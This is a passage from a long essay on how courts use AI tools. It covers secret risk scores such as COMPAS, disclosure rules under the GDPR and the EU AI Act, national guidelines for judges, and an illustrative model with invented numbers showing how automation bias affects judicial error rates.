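Judges' errors aren't independent either, since judges attend the same courses and follow the same precedents. The difference between judges and a model is one of degree, and it calls mainly for testing. A court could find the fault in the example by running files from claimants who were in hospital through the model and comparing its drafts with the correct rule, without knowing how the model came to misread the limit. Knowing the cause would still help the testers guess which other claimants were at risk.

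### Someone who answers for the decision

A litigant can ask a judge to reconsider, and a court system can retrain, discipline or remove a judge who keeps making the same mistake. A model can't be ashamed of an error or lose its job over one. This is a good reason to have a named person responsible for each ruling, even if the model is more accurate than the judge and its outputs come with better explanations.

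A judge can fairly be held responsible for a ruling without a causal explanation of the model, provided the judge has the time, material and authority to disagree with its output. A judge who has ten minutes to approve a 30-page draft is legally responsible for it but has no fair chance to find its errors. Blaming that judge may satisfy the public without making the next ruling any safer. The supplier and the officials who chose the tool and set the workload should also have to answer for faults that a careful judge could not have caught.

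### When a machine malfunctions

Malfunctions are the best argument for causal explanation. If a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims won't help anyone understand the fault. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and GPT-5-nano changed its ruling as a result, no legal reason could have explained the change. To repair such a fault, an engineer has to examine how the system works at what Dennett would call the design level.

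If a judge began to rule for whichever party spoke first, colleagues might reasonably ask for a medical explanation. So the standards for judges and models are more alike than they appear. For both, ordinary reasons are enough until there is evidence of a fault. Models may need deeper inquiry more often, because their faults can be stranger and experience of other people is a poor guide to them.

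Courts can also investigate a model more thoroughly than they can investigate a judge. A judge has a right to privacy and would remember a file on seeing it again, whereas technical staff can rerun a model on altered files without intruding on anyone. Because this evidence is easy to gather and harms nobody, it is reasonable to hold models to a higher standard of testing, even if judges are just as opaque. That reasoning doesn't extend to demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings, which nobody can yet supply.

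### Why public acceptance doesn't prove real oversight

People may accept a court's decision, even when they lose, because they think the procedure was fair. Peluso Lopes draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people look for a chance to be heard, an authority they can trust, respectful treatment and neutrality. She argues that AI can damage this sense of fairness in ways that human judging does not.

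Experiments support her where an algorithm decides alone. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw algorithmic judges as less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and an interpretable algorithm reduced the gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a human would remove the gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief (University of Hong Kong, 2026).

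Adding a human reviewer removed the fairness gap between robot and human courts, even when the review was minimal. It removed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. These group results are less settled than the main finding. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study with one experiment, reports that the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among White participants.

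Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Public approval is evidence of real oversight only if people approve of it more often than of nominal oversight:

odds of real oversight, given approval = prior odds × P(approval | real) / P(approval | nominal)

Suppose 30% of courts review their tools' outputs properly, and the public approves of 80% of courts whether or not they review the outputs properly. The fraction is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so a court with public approval still has only a 30% chance of reviewing them properly. Real litigants often know even less than the participants did, because nobody tells them how long the judge spent on the draft.

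The participants were judging other people's cases, and someone who has just lost a home might care much more than they did about a hurried review. That would make complaints from losing parties more informative than a general survey, but only if those parties could find out how the review was done. A court that wants to know whether its judges catch errors has to measure that directly, for example by counting how many of the known mistakes in test drafts the judges find.

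## What must be disclosed or explained under current rules?

Current rules usually let a party check the facts behind a score, but seldom the formula used to calculate it. When judges use AI themselves, most rules require them to check and approve its output, but few require a record of what it contributed. The European Union's AI Act will add requirements for many judicial tools from 2 December 2027.

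### Challenging a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that such scores are not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

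In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, entitled him to know how COMPAS had reached his scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could correct any wrong answers. He could also argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

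But a list of correct inputs isn't enough to check a score. Loomis could confirm that the report had the right number of arrests, but not that COMPAS had added them up properly or given them a sensible weight. The justices didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and got few answers. The court had refused, over her objection, to let COMPAS's developer submit a brief.

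The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also contain written warnings, for example that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. In a test on lay people, the warnings had no effect on bail decisions.

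Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That limit is hard to enforce. The main evidence that COMPAS had not determined Loomis's sentence was the judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but most of the junior lawyers in Englich's dice experiment also called the number irrelevant, and it still affected their sentences. Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can usually find respectable reasons for a sentence that a score first suggested. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

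A federal court in Texas was more demanding in a case about teachers. Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula, owned by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS kept the formula secret even from the district, and the district didn't check the ratings. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, even with much more access to the code than any teacher had. To correct one rating, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's rating.

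In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their ratings were correct. It relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to arrange their own tests of the samples. The Texas court didn't order SAS to reveal the formula behind the ratings. It reasoned that when a public body makes such serious decisions with a secret formula that people can't challenge, the remedy is to overturn the policy while keeping the formula secret.

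The court let the claim about unfair procedure go forward, but ruled for the district on the other claims because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The two sides settled before trial, so there was no final finding that the district had broken the law. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using the system. The teachers' national union, the AFT, describes a narrower promise to restrict the use of such ratings.

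The two courts differed most on the argument that a score was only one factor. The Wisconsin court accepted it because the judge had given other reasons. The Texas court rejected it because the district's documents set a goal of removing at least 85% of teachers rated "ineffective". The teachers could use those documents to prove the formula's influence, while Loomis had only the judge's account. A defendant whose judge habitually follows scores will rarely find documents that show it.

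Neither ruling settles the question for all American courts. *Loomis* binds only courts in Wisconsin, and the Houston ruling came from a trial court and concerned employment rather than sentencing.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law limits the "one factor" defence more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The right has exceptions for consent, some contracts and decisions that national law authorises. When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

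The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

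The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know the formula. A judge who uses a COMPAS score can't explain it either, for the same reason.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed the gap by ruling, as the law firm Michalsons reports, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Human involvement at the bank therefore didn't take the score outside Article 22. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law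 authorised the scoring.

The ruling has limited reach in courts. The GDPR doesn't cover the work of criminal courts on prosecutions and sentences, which falls under a separate directive. That directive restricts fully automated decisions in similar terms, but its provision on the right of access doesn't mention the logic behind those decisions. The GDPR does apply to civil courts, but it lets countries restrict people's rights to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Data protection authorities also can't supervise courts when they act in their judicial role.

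Even if *SCHUFA* applied fully, many scores would probably not meet its test. The judge in Dane County followed 52% of the cash bail recommendations he or she saw, which is far from "almost all". RisCanvi comes closer, since officials disagree with only 3.2% of its ratings. But agreement is weaker evidence of influence in a court than in a bank, because a judge has a case file and hears from both sides, while a lender may know little about an applicant beyond the score.

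### Explaining the procedure actually applied

*SCHUFA* dealt with who has to explain a score, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

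An Austrian court found this inadequate. When she tried to enforce its ruling, another court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed the data and formula Dun & Bradstreet had used, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

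The CJEU took a middle course, requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by the data protection site datenschutz notizen. According to the court's press release, simply handing over an algorithm is not an adequate explanation, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

The second option is a counterfactual statement. As in Daniel's case, several such statements may be true, and the company can choose which one to give.

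The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A company that uses a points formula can provide one by describing the factors and how they affected the total. If it uses a language model, the model's stated reasoning would not be enough, and the company would have to test how changing the inputs changes the output.

Trade secrecy doesn't automatically defeat the request. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this review as private. Loomis had no such option, although a judge could have examined the COMPAS formula without publishing it. Such a review helps only if the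 judge understands the formula or has an expert who does.

The right to an explanation applies only when there is an automated decision, so its reach in courts is as limited as that of *SCHUFA*. Enforcing it can also be slow. The Austrian court ruled for the customer in October 2019, and the CJEU explained in February 2025 what she was entitled to. A defendant in jail awaiting trial could not use a remedy that takes more than five years.

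### Which judicial tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. They also include similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these.

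Under Article 6(3), a tool on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act names four kinds of tool that can qualify:

- a tool for a narrow procedural task
- a tool that improves work a person has already finished
- a tool that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
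- a tool for a task that prepares for an assessment

A tool that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, so a supplier couldn't claim it for an AI system that scores defendants. Suppliers decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt and must document their reasons.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymiser that removes names from judgments | Not high-risk | The Act's introductory text gives anonymisation as an example of administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases |
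| Summariser of case files | Depends on how judges use it | It could be a preparatory task, but it can also influence how a judge understands the facts |
| Generator of draft judgments | High-risk | It applies the law to the facts and proposes an outcome |

A summariser is the hardest tool to classify. The better reading is that it is high-risk if the supplier expects judges to rely on the summary when they decide facts. A summary can replace the documents, and leaving out a fact could then change the verdict. A supplier could argue that a summariser only prepares material for the judge, as an index does, although an index directs the judge to the documents. The supplier has a commercial reason to prefer this reading, and a litigant may never learn that the supplier chose it.

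The same language model can be exempt for one task and not for another. It can be exempt when it corrects the grammar of a judge's finished judgment, because it is improving completed human work, but not when it writes the reasons. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the supplier's duties. A court that adopted a general chatbot to draft judgments, when its developer may never have intended it for courts, could therefore become responsible for much more than checking its output.

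### What the Act will require for high-risk tools

Article 13 requires suppliers to design high-risk tools so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. The article requires transparency but does not ban complex models, so a supplier could comply by giving a court good information about a language model's error rates. The supplier owes this information to the court, not to the parties.

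Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a tool be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The court has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements address the right problem, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a draft.

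Article 86 gives people affected by a court's decision the right to ask for an explanation if the court based the decision on the output of a high-risk tool and the decision has legal effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court must explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under a separate duty, it must tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to help make decisions about them.

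Article 86 could be very useful to a litigant because it covers the tool's role, which may not be included in a judgment's ordinary reasons. For example, an employee who lost her claim could learn that the court had used a drafting tool, that the tool had proposed dismissal and that the judge had adopted its account of the time limit.

The right has two weak points. It does not cover a tool that the supplier classes as exempt, even if a summary from that tool misled the judge. Parties may also dispute when a decision counts as based on an output. A judge could say, as the judge in Loomis's case did, that the decision would have been the same without the tool. European courts have not yet settled how strong the connection between the output and the decision must be.

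Suppliers and courts also have duties before anyone uses a tool, including managing risks under Article 9 and, for public bodies, assessing the tool's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27.

### What judges must disclose about their own use

Outside the AI Act, judicial authorities have written their own rules for judges who use AI. Some forbid certain uses, some require disclosure, and some require a record. A rule that is strict on one of these points may not cover the others.

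England and Wales has focused on human responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the approach as "cautious but positive" and allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work. Judges remain fully accountable, and a central group oversees the development, testing and use of AI tools.

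Judges in England and Wales already have an approved AI tool. In November 2025, the justice minister told Parliament that they had received secure versions of Microsoft Copilot (Sackman, 2025, *Courts*). The legal news site Legal Cheek doesn't mention any duty to tell the parties when a judge has used AI in their case. The judiciary's first AI guidance, from December 2023, stated that judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

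Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said that he took full responsibility for the text and already knew the answer, so he could recognise whether the output was acceptable. That is a good defence of his use, but it doesn't cover a judge who asks for a summary of a file they have no time to read, because that judge can't tell what the summary has left out.

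Quebec's September 2026 guidelines restrict AI use more tightly. Global News reports that judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or write those parts of a decision. Quebec's courts had no approved generative AI tool when they issued the guidelines.

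The guidelines also prohibit any use of AI that in effect determines the outcome, even if the judge didn't intend it. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a judge may not notice the effect. A judge could ask a tool to find passages about a witness's eyesight, receive three of the four relevant passages, and reach a different view of the witness than if all four had been included. The request fits the permitted category, but the omission may have decided the case.

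Some judges disclose more about their use of AI than their courts require. The National Law Review describes a standing order in which Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, explains how she uses AI. She mainly uses Westlaw CoCounsel for legal research, organising complex cases and testing her rulings against case law. Her order permits AI for administrative and drafting help but not for judicial decisions. She had already required lawyers to disclose some uses of AI to their opponents, and thought it would be unfair not to meet the same expectations herself.

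Lawyers can learn from her order which questions to ask, but it describes only her general practice. A lawyer who knows that she may use AI to organise complex cases still doesn't know whether she used it in a particular case, or what it left out. She issued the order on her own initiative, so Illinois litigants before other judges may learn nothing about those judges' use of AI.

Judges in Colombia have a stronger duty to disclose their use of AI. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court reviewed a case about medical fees for an autistic child, in which a judge had put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The court found no violation of due process because the judge had not let ChatGPT replace his own decision. It also set out principles for future cases, under which judges who use AI must disclose that they used it, how extensively, and where its results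 appear in the proceedings, so that the parties can understand and contest them. The judge's openness helped make the review possible, since the court might not otherwise have known that he had used ChatGPT.

Under Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice (2025), judges can choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An auditor can therefore look for patterns across many cases, but a losing party may not know that AI was used.

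### Rules for parties, witnesses and arbitrators

Rules and proposals for other people in a case are often stricter than those for judges. On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, issued recommendations on using AI to prepare court documents. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the Council recommended that ordinary witnesses declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. AI counts as influencing a statement if it affects which facts the statement contains, even if it wrote none of the text. Expert witnesses could use AI in these ways but would have to declare it.

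Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) explains that the council did not propose a similar declaration for judges because their use of AI was outside its terms of reference. If the recommendations become rules, a witness will have to declare that AI didn't select the events in their statement, while a judge may read an AI summary of the whole file without telling anyone. Witnesses give evidence and judges evaluate it, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the council's concern about selection applies to both, because AI can change what a witness describes and an AI summary can change what a judge believes happened.

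Two American proposals would also leave most judicial use of AI unaffected. One is proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary opened it for public comment in August 2025. The rule would not have helped someone like Loomis even in a federal court, because the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply to sentencing or bail.

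California's Senate Bill 574 would require lawyers to check AI-generated material and would prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The state Senate passed it in January 2026, but it still needed approval from the Assembly and the governor. The status of both proposals may have changed since those dates, so anyone relying on them should check it.

Under the California bill, it is hard to say whether an arbitrator has delegated part of the decision if a tool like the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator analyses each issue and drafts the award, and the arbitrator then reviews and signs it. The association could argue that the arbitrator makes every final choice. To dispute this, a party would need to know what the draft proposed and what the arbitrator changed, but the parties never see the draft.

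### Approval without a record

A rule can require a judge to approve all of an AI tool's output without requiring anyone to keep a record of that output. Suppose two judges each receive an AI draft that dismisses an employee's claim as late. The first spends three hours reading the file and checking the authorities, finds the draft correct and signs it unchanged. The second reads the draft for three minutes and signs it. Both have approved the output, and their rulings may be identical.

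Disclosure alone would not distinguish these judges either, because both could truthfully write that they had used AI to prepare a draft and had reviewed it. It would give the employee a useful reason to look more closely at the ruling, but she couldn't tell how carefully the judge had reviewed the draft or whether the tool had omitted a document that helped her case.

A more useful record would contain the draft, the exact model and settings, the documents the model received, and the judge's changes. If page 88 of the file recorded an agreement to extend the deadline, an appeal court could check whether the model had received that page and left the agreement out of its draft. Technical staff could also use the record to rerun the model on altered files.

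Under the AI Act, high-risk tools will have to log certain events automatically, and courts that use them will generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. But the logs are meant for monitoring the system, and they need not show which sentences of a draft the judge kept. Six months may also be too short, since an appeal can take longer. These rules don't cover exempt tools, so a court may have no record of a summary that a judge read instead of the file.

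There are good reasons to be careful with such records. Judges traditionally deliberate in private, and parties don't normally see a clerk's memo or a judge's first draft. A government could use detailed logs to put pressure on judges whose rulings it disliked. Judges who knew the system timed their reviews might also leave a document open without reading it.

These objections are stronger against publishing the records than against keeping them. A court could seal the records and open them only to an appeal court or an independent auditor with a specific reason to look. A complete record could prove that a judge adopted the model's mistaken account of a time limit word for word, but it could not show whether the judge would have made the same mistake working alone.

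## How should a risk analysis weigh what is known about the model?

Knowing how a model works lowers risk only if it helps someone prevent, catch or correct a wrong decision. A risk analysis should therefore estimate how many errors an explanation is likely to remove, and give equal credit to a test or a recording that removes as many.

### Explanations in existing methods

Published methods for assessing AI in courts differ on whether a court has to understand a tool. The strictest wording is in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), which recommends that courts adopt tools with the "ability to explain their rationale for decisions". Read literally, this would rule out language models, because the reasons they write may not be what caused their answers. Yet the draft also lists summarising and drafting basic legal documents among the uses of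 these models, as long as someone verifies the output. More practically, it advises judges to use a model to find material they can evaluate themselves, not to research questions on which they couldn't spot a mistake.

UNESCO has since issued final guidelines, which may differ from the draft. Odisha Plus (2025) reports that over 36,000 people from the justice systems of more than 160 countries took part in the consultation, and that the guidelines treat AI as an aid to human judgment, not a substitute.

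In the United States, *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) says that legal professionals must understand either how a tool works or what an independent, trusted evaluation found about its risks. It comes from the AI Policy Consortium run by the Thomson Reuters Institute (TRI) and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state courts. Relying on an evaluation is more realistic for language models, but the evaluation has to be good. Runyon (2025), in *Generative AI in legal*, warns that suppliers may tune their systems to known tests and advises courts to build their own tests. Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools through Westlaw, which is another reason to want evaluators with no stake in the result.

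The EU's AI Act also relies on testing. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 9* requires suppliers of high-risk tools to set measures and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand and test the tools against them. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A supplier could meet these requirements without explaining any of the tool's outputs.

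In *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) offers a questionnaire for organisations that build or use legal AI. Nine of its 35 questions concern explainability, such as which methods the organisation used and whether users can request a personal explanation. None covers whether the explanations are faithful or help anyone catch a mistake, so a supplier could answer all nine well even if its explanations led judges to accept more errors.

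### Influence on the judge in existing methods

In February 2025, the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* rated drafting an opinion with AI as a moderate risk and asked for a person to verify citations and check quality. In August, the consortium moved substantive opinions to high risk because of their effect on precedent and individual rights. An NCSC web page still lists opinion drafting as moderate. The August rating is better, since a draft can sway a judge towards the wrong result even if every citation is correct.

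The August document has a further category for uses that are unacceptable even with a human in charge, including cases where an initial draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". This accounts for anchoring, but almost any draft opinion could have that effect, so the same draft seems to belong in both categories. To choose between them, a court needs some estimate of how strong the influence is.

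Under the AI Act, the supplier's duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Suppliers have to consider the training and working conditions they can expect in a court, but if a judge has only ten minutes per file, they can't change that. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and the organisations that use their tools.

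The European Commission's *Article 27*, as adopted in 2024, sets out the court's own duty. Before a public body first uses a high-risk tool, it must describe how and how often it will use the tool, whom the tool could harm and in what ways, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Describing the oversight doesn't show that it works. A court may also reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, which would be misleading if the earlier court gave its judges twice as much time to oversee the tool.

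UNESCO's draft focuses more on what happens after the decision. It recommends that parties be able to contest a decision made with AI support, and that they learn what inputs the tool received and how its output informed the decision. If a tool seems to be causing harm, the draft recommends suspending it while the court investigates.

The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts*, a workbook for Indian courts, calls for a separate risk assessment for each use of a tool and recommends prohibiting uses in the highest risk class. Before that assessment, a court must score at least 60% on its own readiness and answer every essential question positively. The essential questions matter because, in a percentage score alone, good data security could make up for judges having no time to check the tool's outputs.

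These methods help a court identify what could go wrong. To decide whether to use a tool, the court also needs to estimate whether a judge makes fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

### A simple model of assisted error

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers yes-or-no decisions with a right answer, such as whether a claim is too late. Let p be the tool's error rate, a the adoption when wrong, and o the share of correct outputs that the judge wrongly overrides:

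assisted error = p × a + (1 − p) × o

Suppose a judge working alone gets 12% of cases wrong. The tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the judge wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs.

| | Adoption when wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | 12% |
| Tool with no explanation | 60% | 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% |
| Tool with a merely persuasive explanation | 80% | 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% |
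| Tool with a checkable explanation | 30% | 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.5% |

The tool and its error rate are the same in all three assisted rows, but with the persuasive explanation the judge does slightly worse than with no tool. The tool stops helping once the judge accepts more than 75% of its wrong outputs.

Telling judges to be more suspicious may not help. In this example, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so raising o, the rate of wrongful overrides, by one percentage point cancels the benefit of lowering a, the rate at which judges adopt wrong outputs, by nine points. If a general warning lowered a from 60% to 40% but raised o from 5% to 10%, the error rate would rise from 10.5% to 13%. A checkable explanation is better because it helps the judge reject the wrong outputs specifically.

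The numbers can also affect each other. Suppose the supplier halves the tool's error rate to 5%. If judges check as carefully as before, assisted error drops to 7.75%. If they start to trust the tool and accept 90% of its wrong outputs, it drops only to 9.25%, and more than half of the improvement disappears.

A court could estimate a and o by giving judges practice drafts, some with known errors, and counting which ones they accept. The results would probably be too favourable, because judges read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Courts seldom collect such figures in real cases. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, lists 176 digital and AI tools for justice systems. It added 51 of these in 2025, including 33 for decision support. But CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026)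 finds that countries have no systematic way to collect and analyse data on the effects of AI tools.

The model is too simple for decisions with more than two possible results. A judge who rejects a wrong damages figure can still choose another wrong figure close to it.

### Corrections, severity and repeated errors

Some wrong decisions don't last, because an appeal court or a later review corrects them. Let r be the share of errors that someone corrects:

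lasting error = assisted error × (1 − r)

If appeals correct 30% of the errors of a judge working alone, the lasting error rate is 12% × 0.70, or 8.4%. With the unexplained tool and the same share of corrections, it is about 7.4%. But parties who never see the draft may find fewer of its errors. If the share of corrections drops to 15%, the lasting error rate is about 8.9%, which is worse than without the tool. In this example, the tool lowers the lasting error rate only if appeals correct more than 20% of the errors made with it.

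This calculation also treats a late correction as equal to an early one, even though a defendant who wins an appeal after three months in jail doesn't get those months back.

A tool can reduce the number of errors and still increase the harm. Suppose needless detention does twice as much harm as a risky release, and a court makes 1,000 bail decisions:

| | Needless detentions | Risky releases | All errors | Harm |
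|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40 | 80 | 120 | 40 × 2 + 80 = 160 |
| Judge with tool | 70 | 35 | 105 | 70 × 2 + 35 = 175 |

An average error rate can hide who the errors affect. Suppose one claimant in ten was in hospital when the dismissal letter arrived, and the tool misreads the time limit for all of them but gets every other claim right. Its error rate is still 10% and the assisted error rate 10.5%, but the court now decides 60% of the hospital claims wrongly, compared with 5% of the others. A judge working alone gets 12% of both kinds wrong, so claimants who were in hospital would be much safer without the tool.

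Such a fault does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. If courts receive 40 hospital claims a month, they decide 24 of them wrongly. That makes 72 wrong decisions if someone finds the fault after three months, and 576 if it takes two years.

### Where understanding makes a difference

Understanding the tool can reduce its errors before a court adopts it, help the judge catch an error in a particular case, or help people correct errors afterwards. The table starts from p = 10%, a = 60%, o = 5% and r = 30%, and changes one number at a time.

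| Change | Lasting error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Testers find faults, and the tool's error rate halves | 5.4% |
| The judge accepts half as many wrong outputs | 5.3% |
| Corrections rise from 30% to 50% of errors | 5.3% |

The three improvements are worth about the same here but require different kinds of knowledge, so a court should look for the one it can achieve most easily.

Before adoption, testers need to know what causes the tool's answers. If they learn that it counts from the date on the letter, they can guess that it will fail people who read their letters late, and test that. The court could send all hospital claims to judges without a draft, without waiting for the supplier to fix the fault. This would bring assisted error down to 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 5%, or 5.7%. That is lower than the 7.5% achieved with a checkable explanation, and it doesn't require judges to understand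 any individual output.

A page reference lets the judge check the model's draft during the case, but the court also needs a way to find other people affected by the same error afterwards. If one claimant wins an appeal by showing that the model misread the time limit, the court could use records of which rulings used the model's drafts to find the other rulings and reopen them.

### A transcription tool, a bail score and a draft judgment

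The consortium rates transcription as a moderate risk. HMCTS (2026), the courts service of England and Wales, is exploring AI transcription and includes "explainable" in its definition of safe AI. For checking a transcript, though, a recording is more useful than an explanation. Suppose a witness says "I didn't hit him" and the software writes "I did hit him". A judge can catch the error by listening to the recording, though an engineer might want to know why the software made it.

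Suppose the transcription tool reverses the meaning of 20 out of 1,000 important answers, and judges accept 19 of them because the wrong sentence reads as naturally as the right one. If the parties receive both the transcript and the recording and correct 15 errors, four remain. If the court has deleted the recording, all 19 may remain. The court should also test the tool on local accents, in case most of the errors affect one group of witnesses. The risk depends on how the court uses the text. Runyon notes that a translation tool can move from low to high risk as its use changes. The same is true of a transcript that is first used to find passages and later replaces the recording as evidence.

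A bail score has to be turned into a recommendation to detain or release before it fits the risk model. If a defendant is given a 45% chance of arrest and is not arrested, that doesn't make the score wrong. The recommendation can be wrong, and whether it is depends partly on where officials set the threshold for detention. The court also can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so it can only estimate p, the probability that a recommendation is wrong.

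These scores lose little accuracy when the formula has to be one that people can read, and clerical errors become easier to correct. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports contain a wrong entry that changes the recommendation, and judges accept 60% of wrong recommendations. If the formula is secret and the inputs aren't listed, judges make 24 wrong decisions. If defence lawyers can check the calculation and catch half of the wrong entries before the hearing, judges make 12. But an open formula doesn't necessarily improve decisions overall. The one used in Dane County produced no clear improvement, so a court should also ask what it would gain from having a score at all.

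For draft judgments, the answer depends on the issue the court must decide. Whether a claim is late usually has a right answer, so the court can test the tool on old files, and the judge can check the dates in the draft. If the case depends on whether a witness is telling the truth, there may be no agreed answer to test against. Nobody can then estimate p or tell whether accepting the draft makes an error more or less likely. The consortium treats the credibility of witnesses as a matter for human judgment alone. That is sensible even if AI drafts are good on average, because the judge could not recognise the bad ones.

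### Substitutes for an explanation

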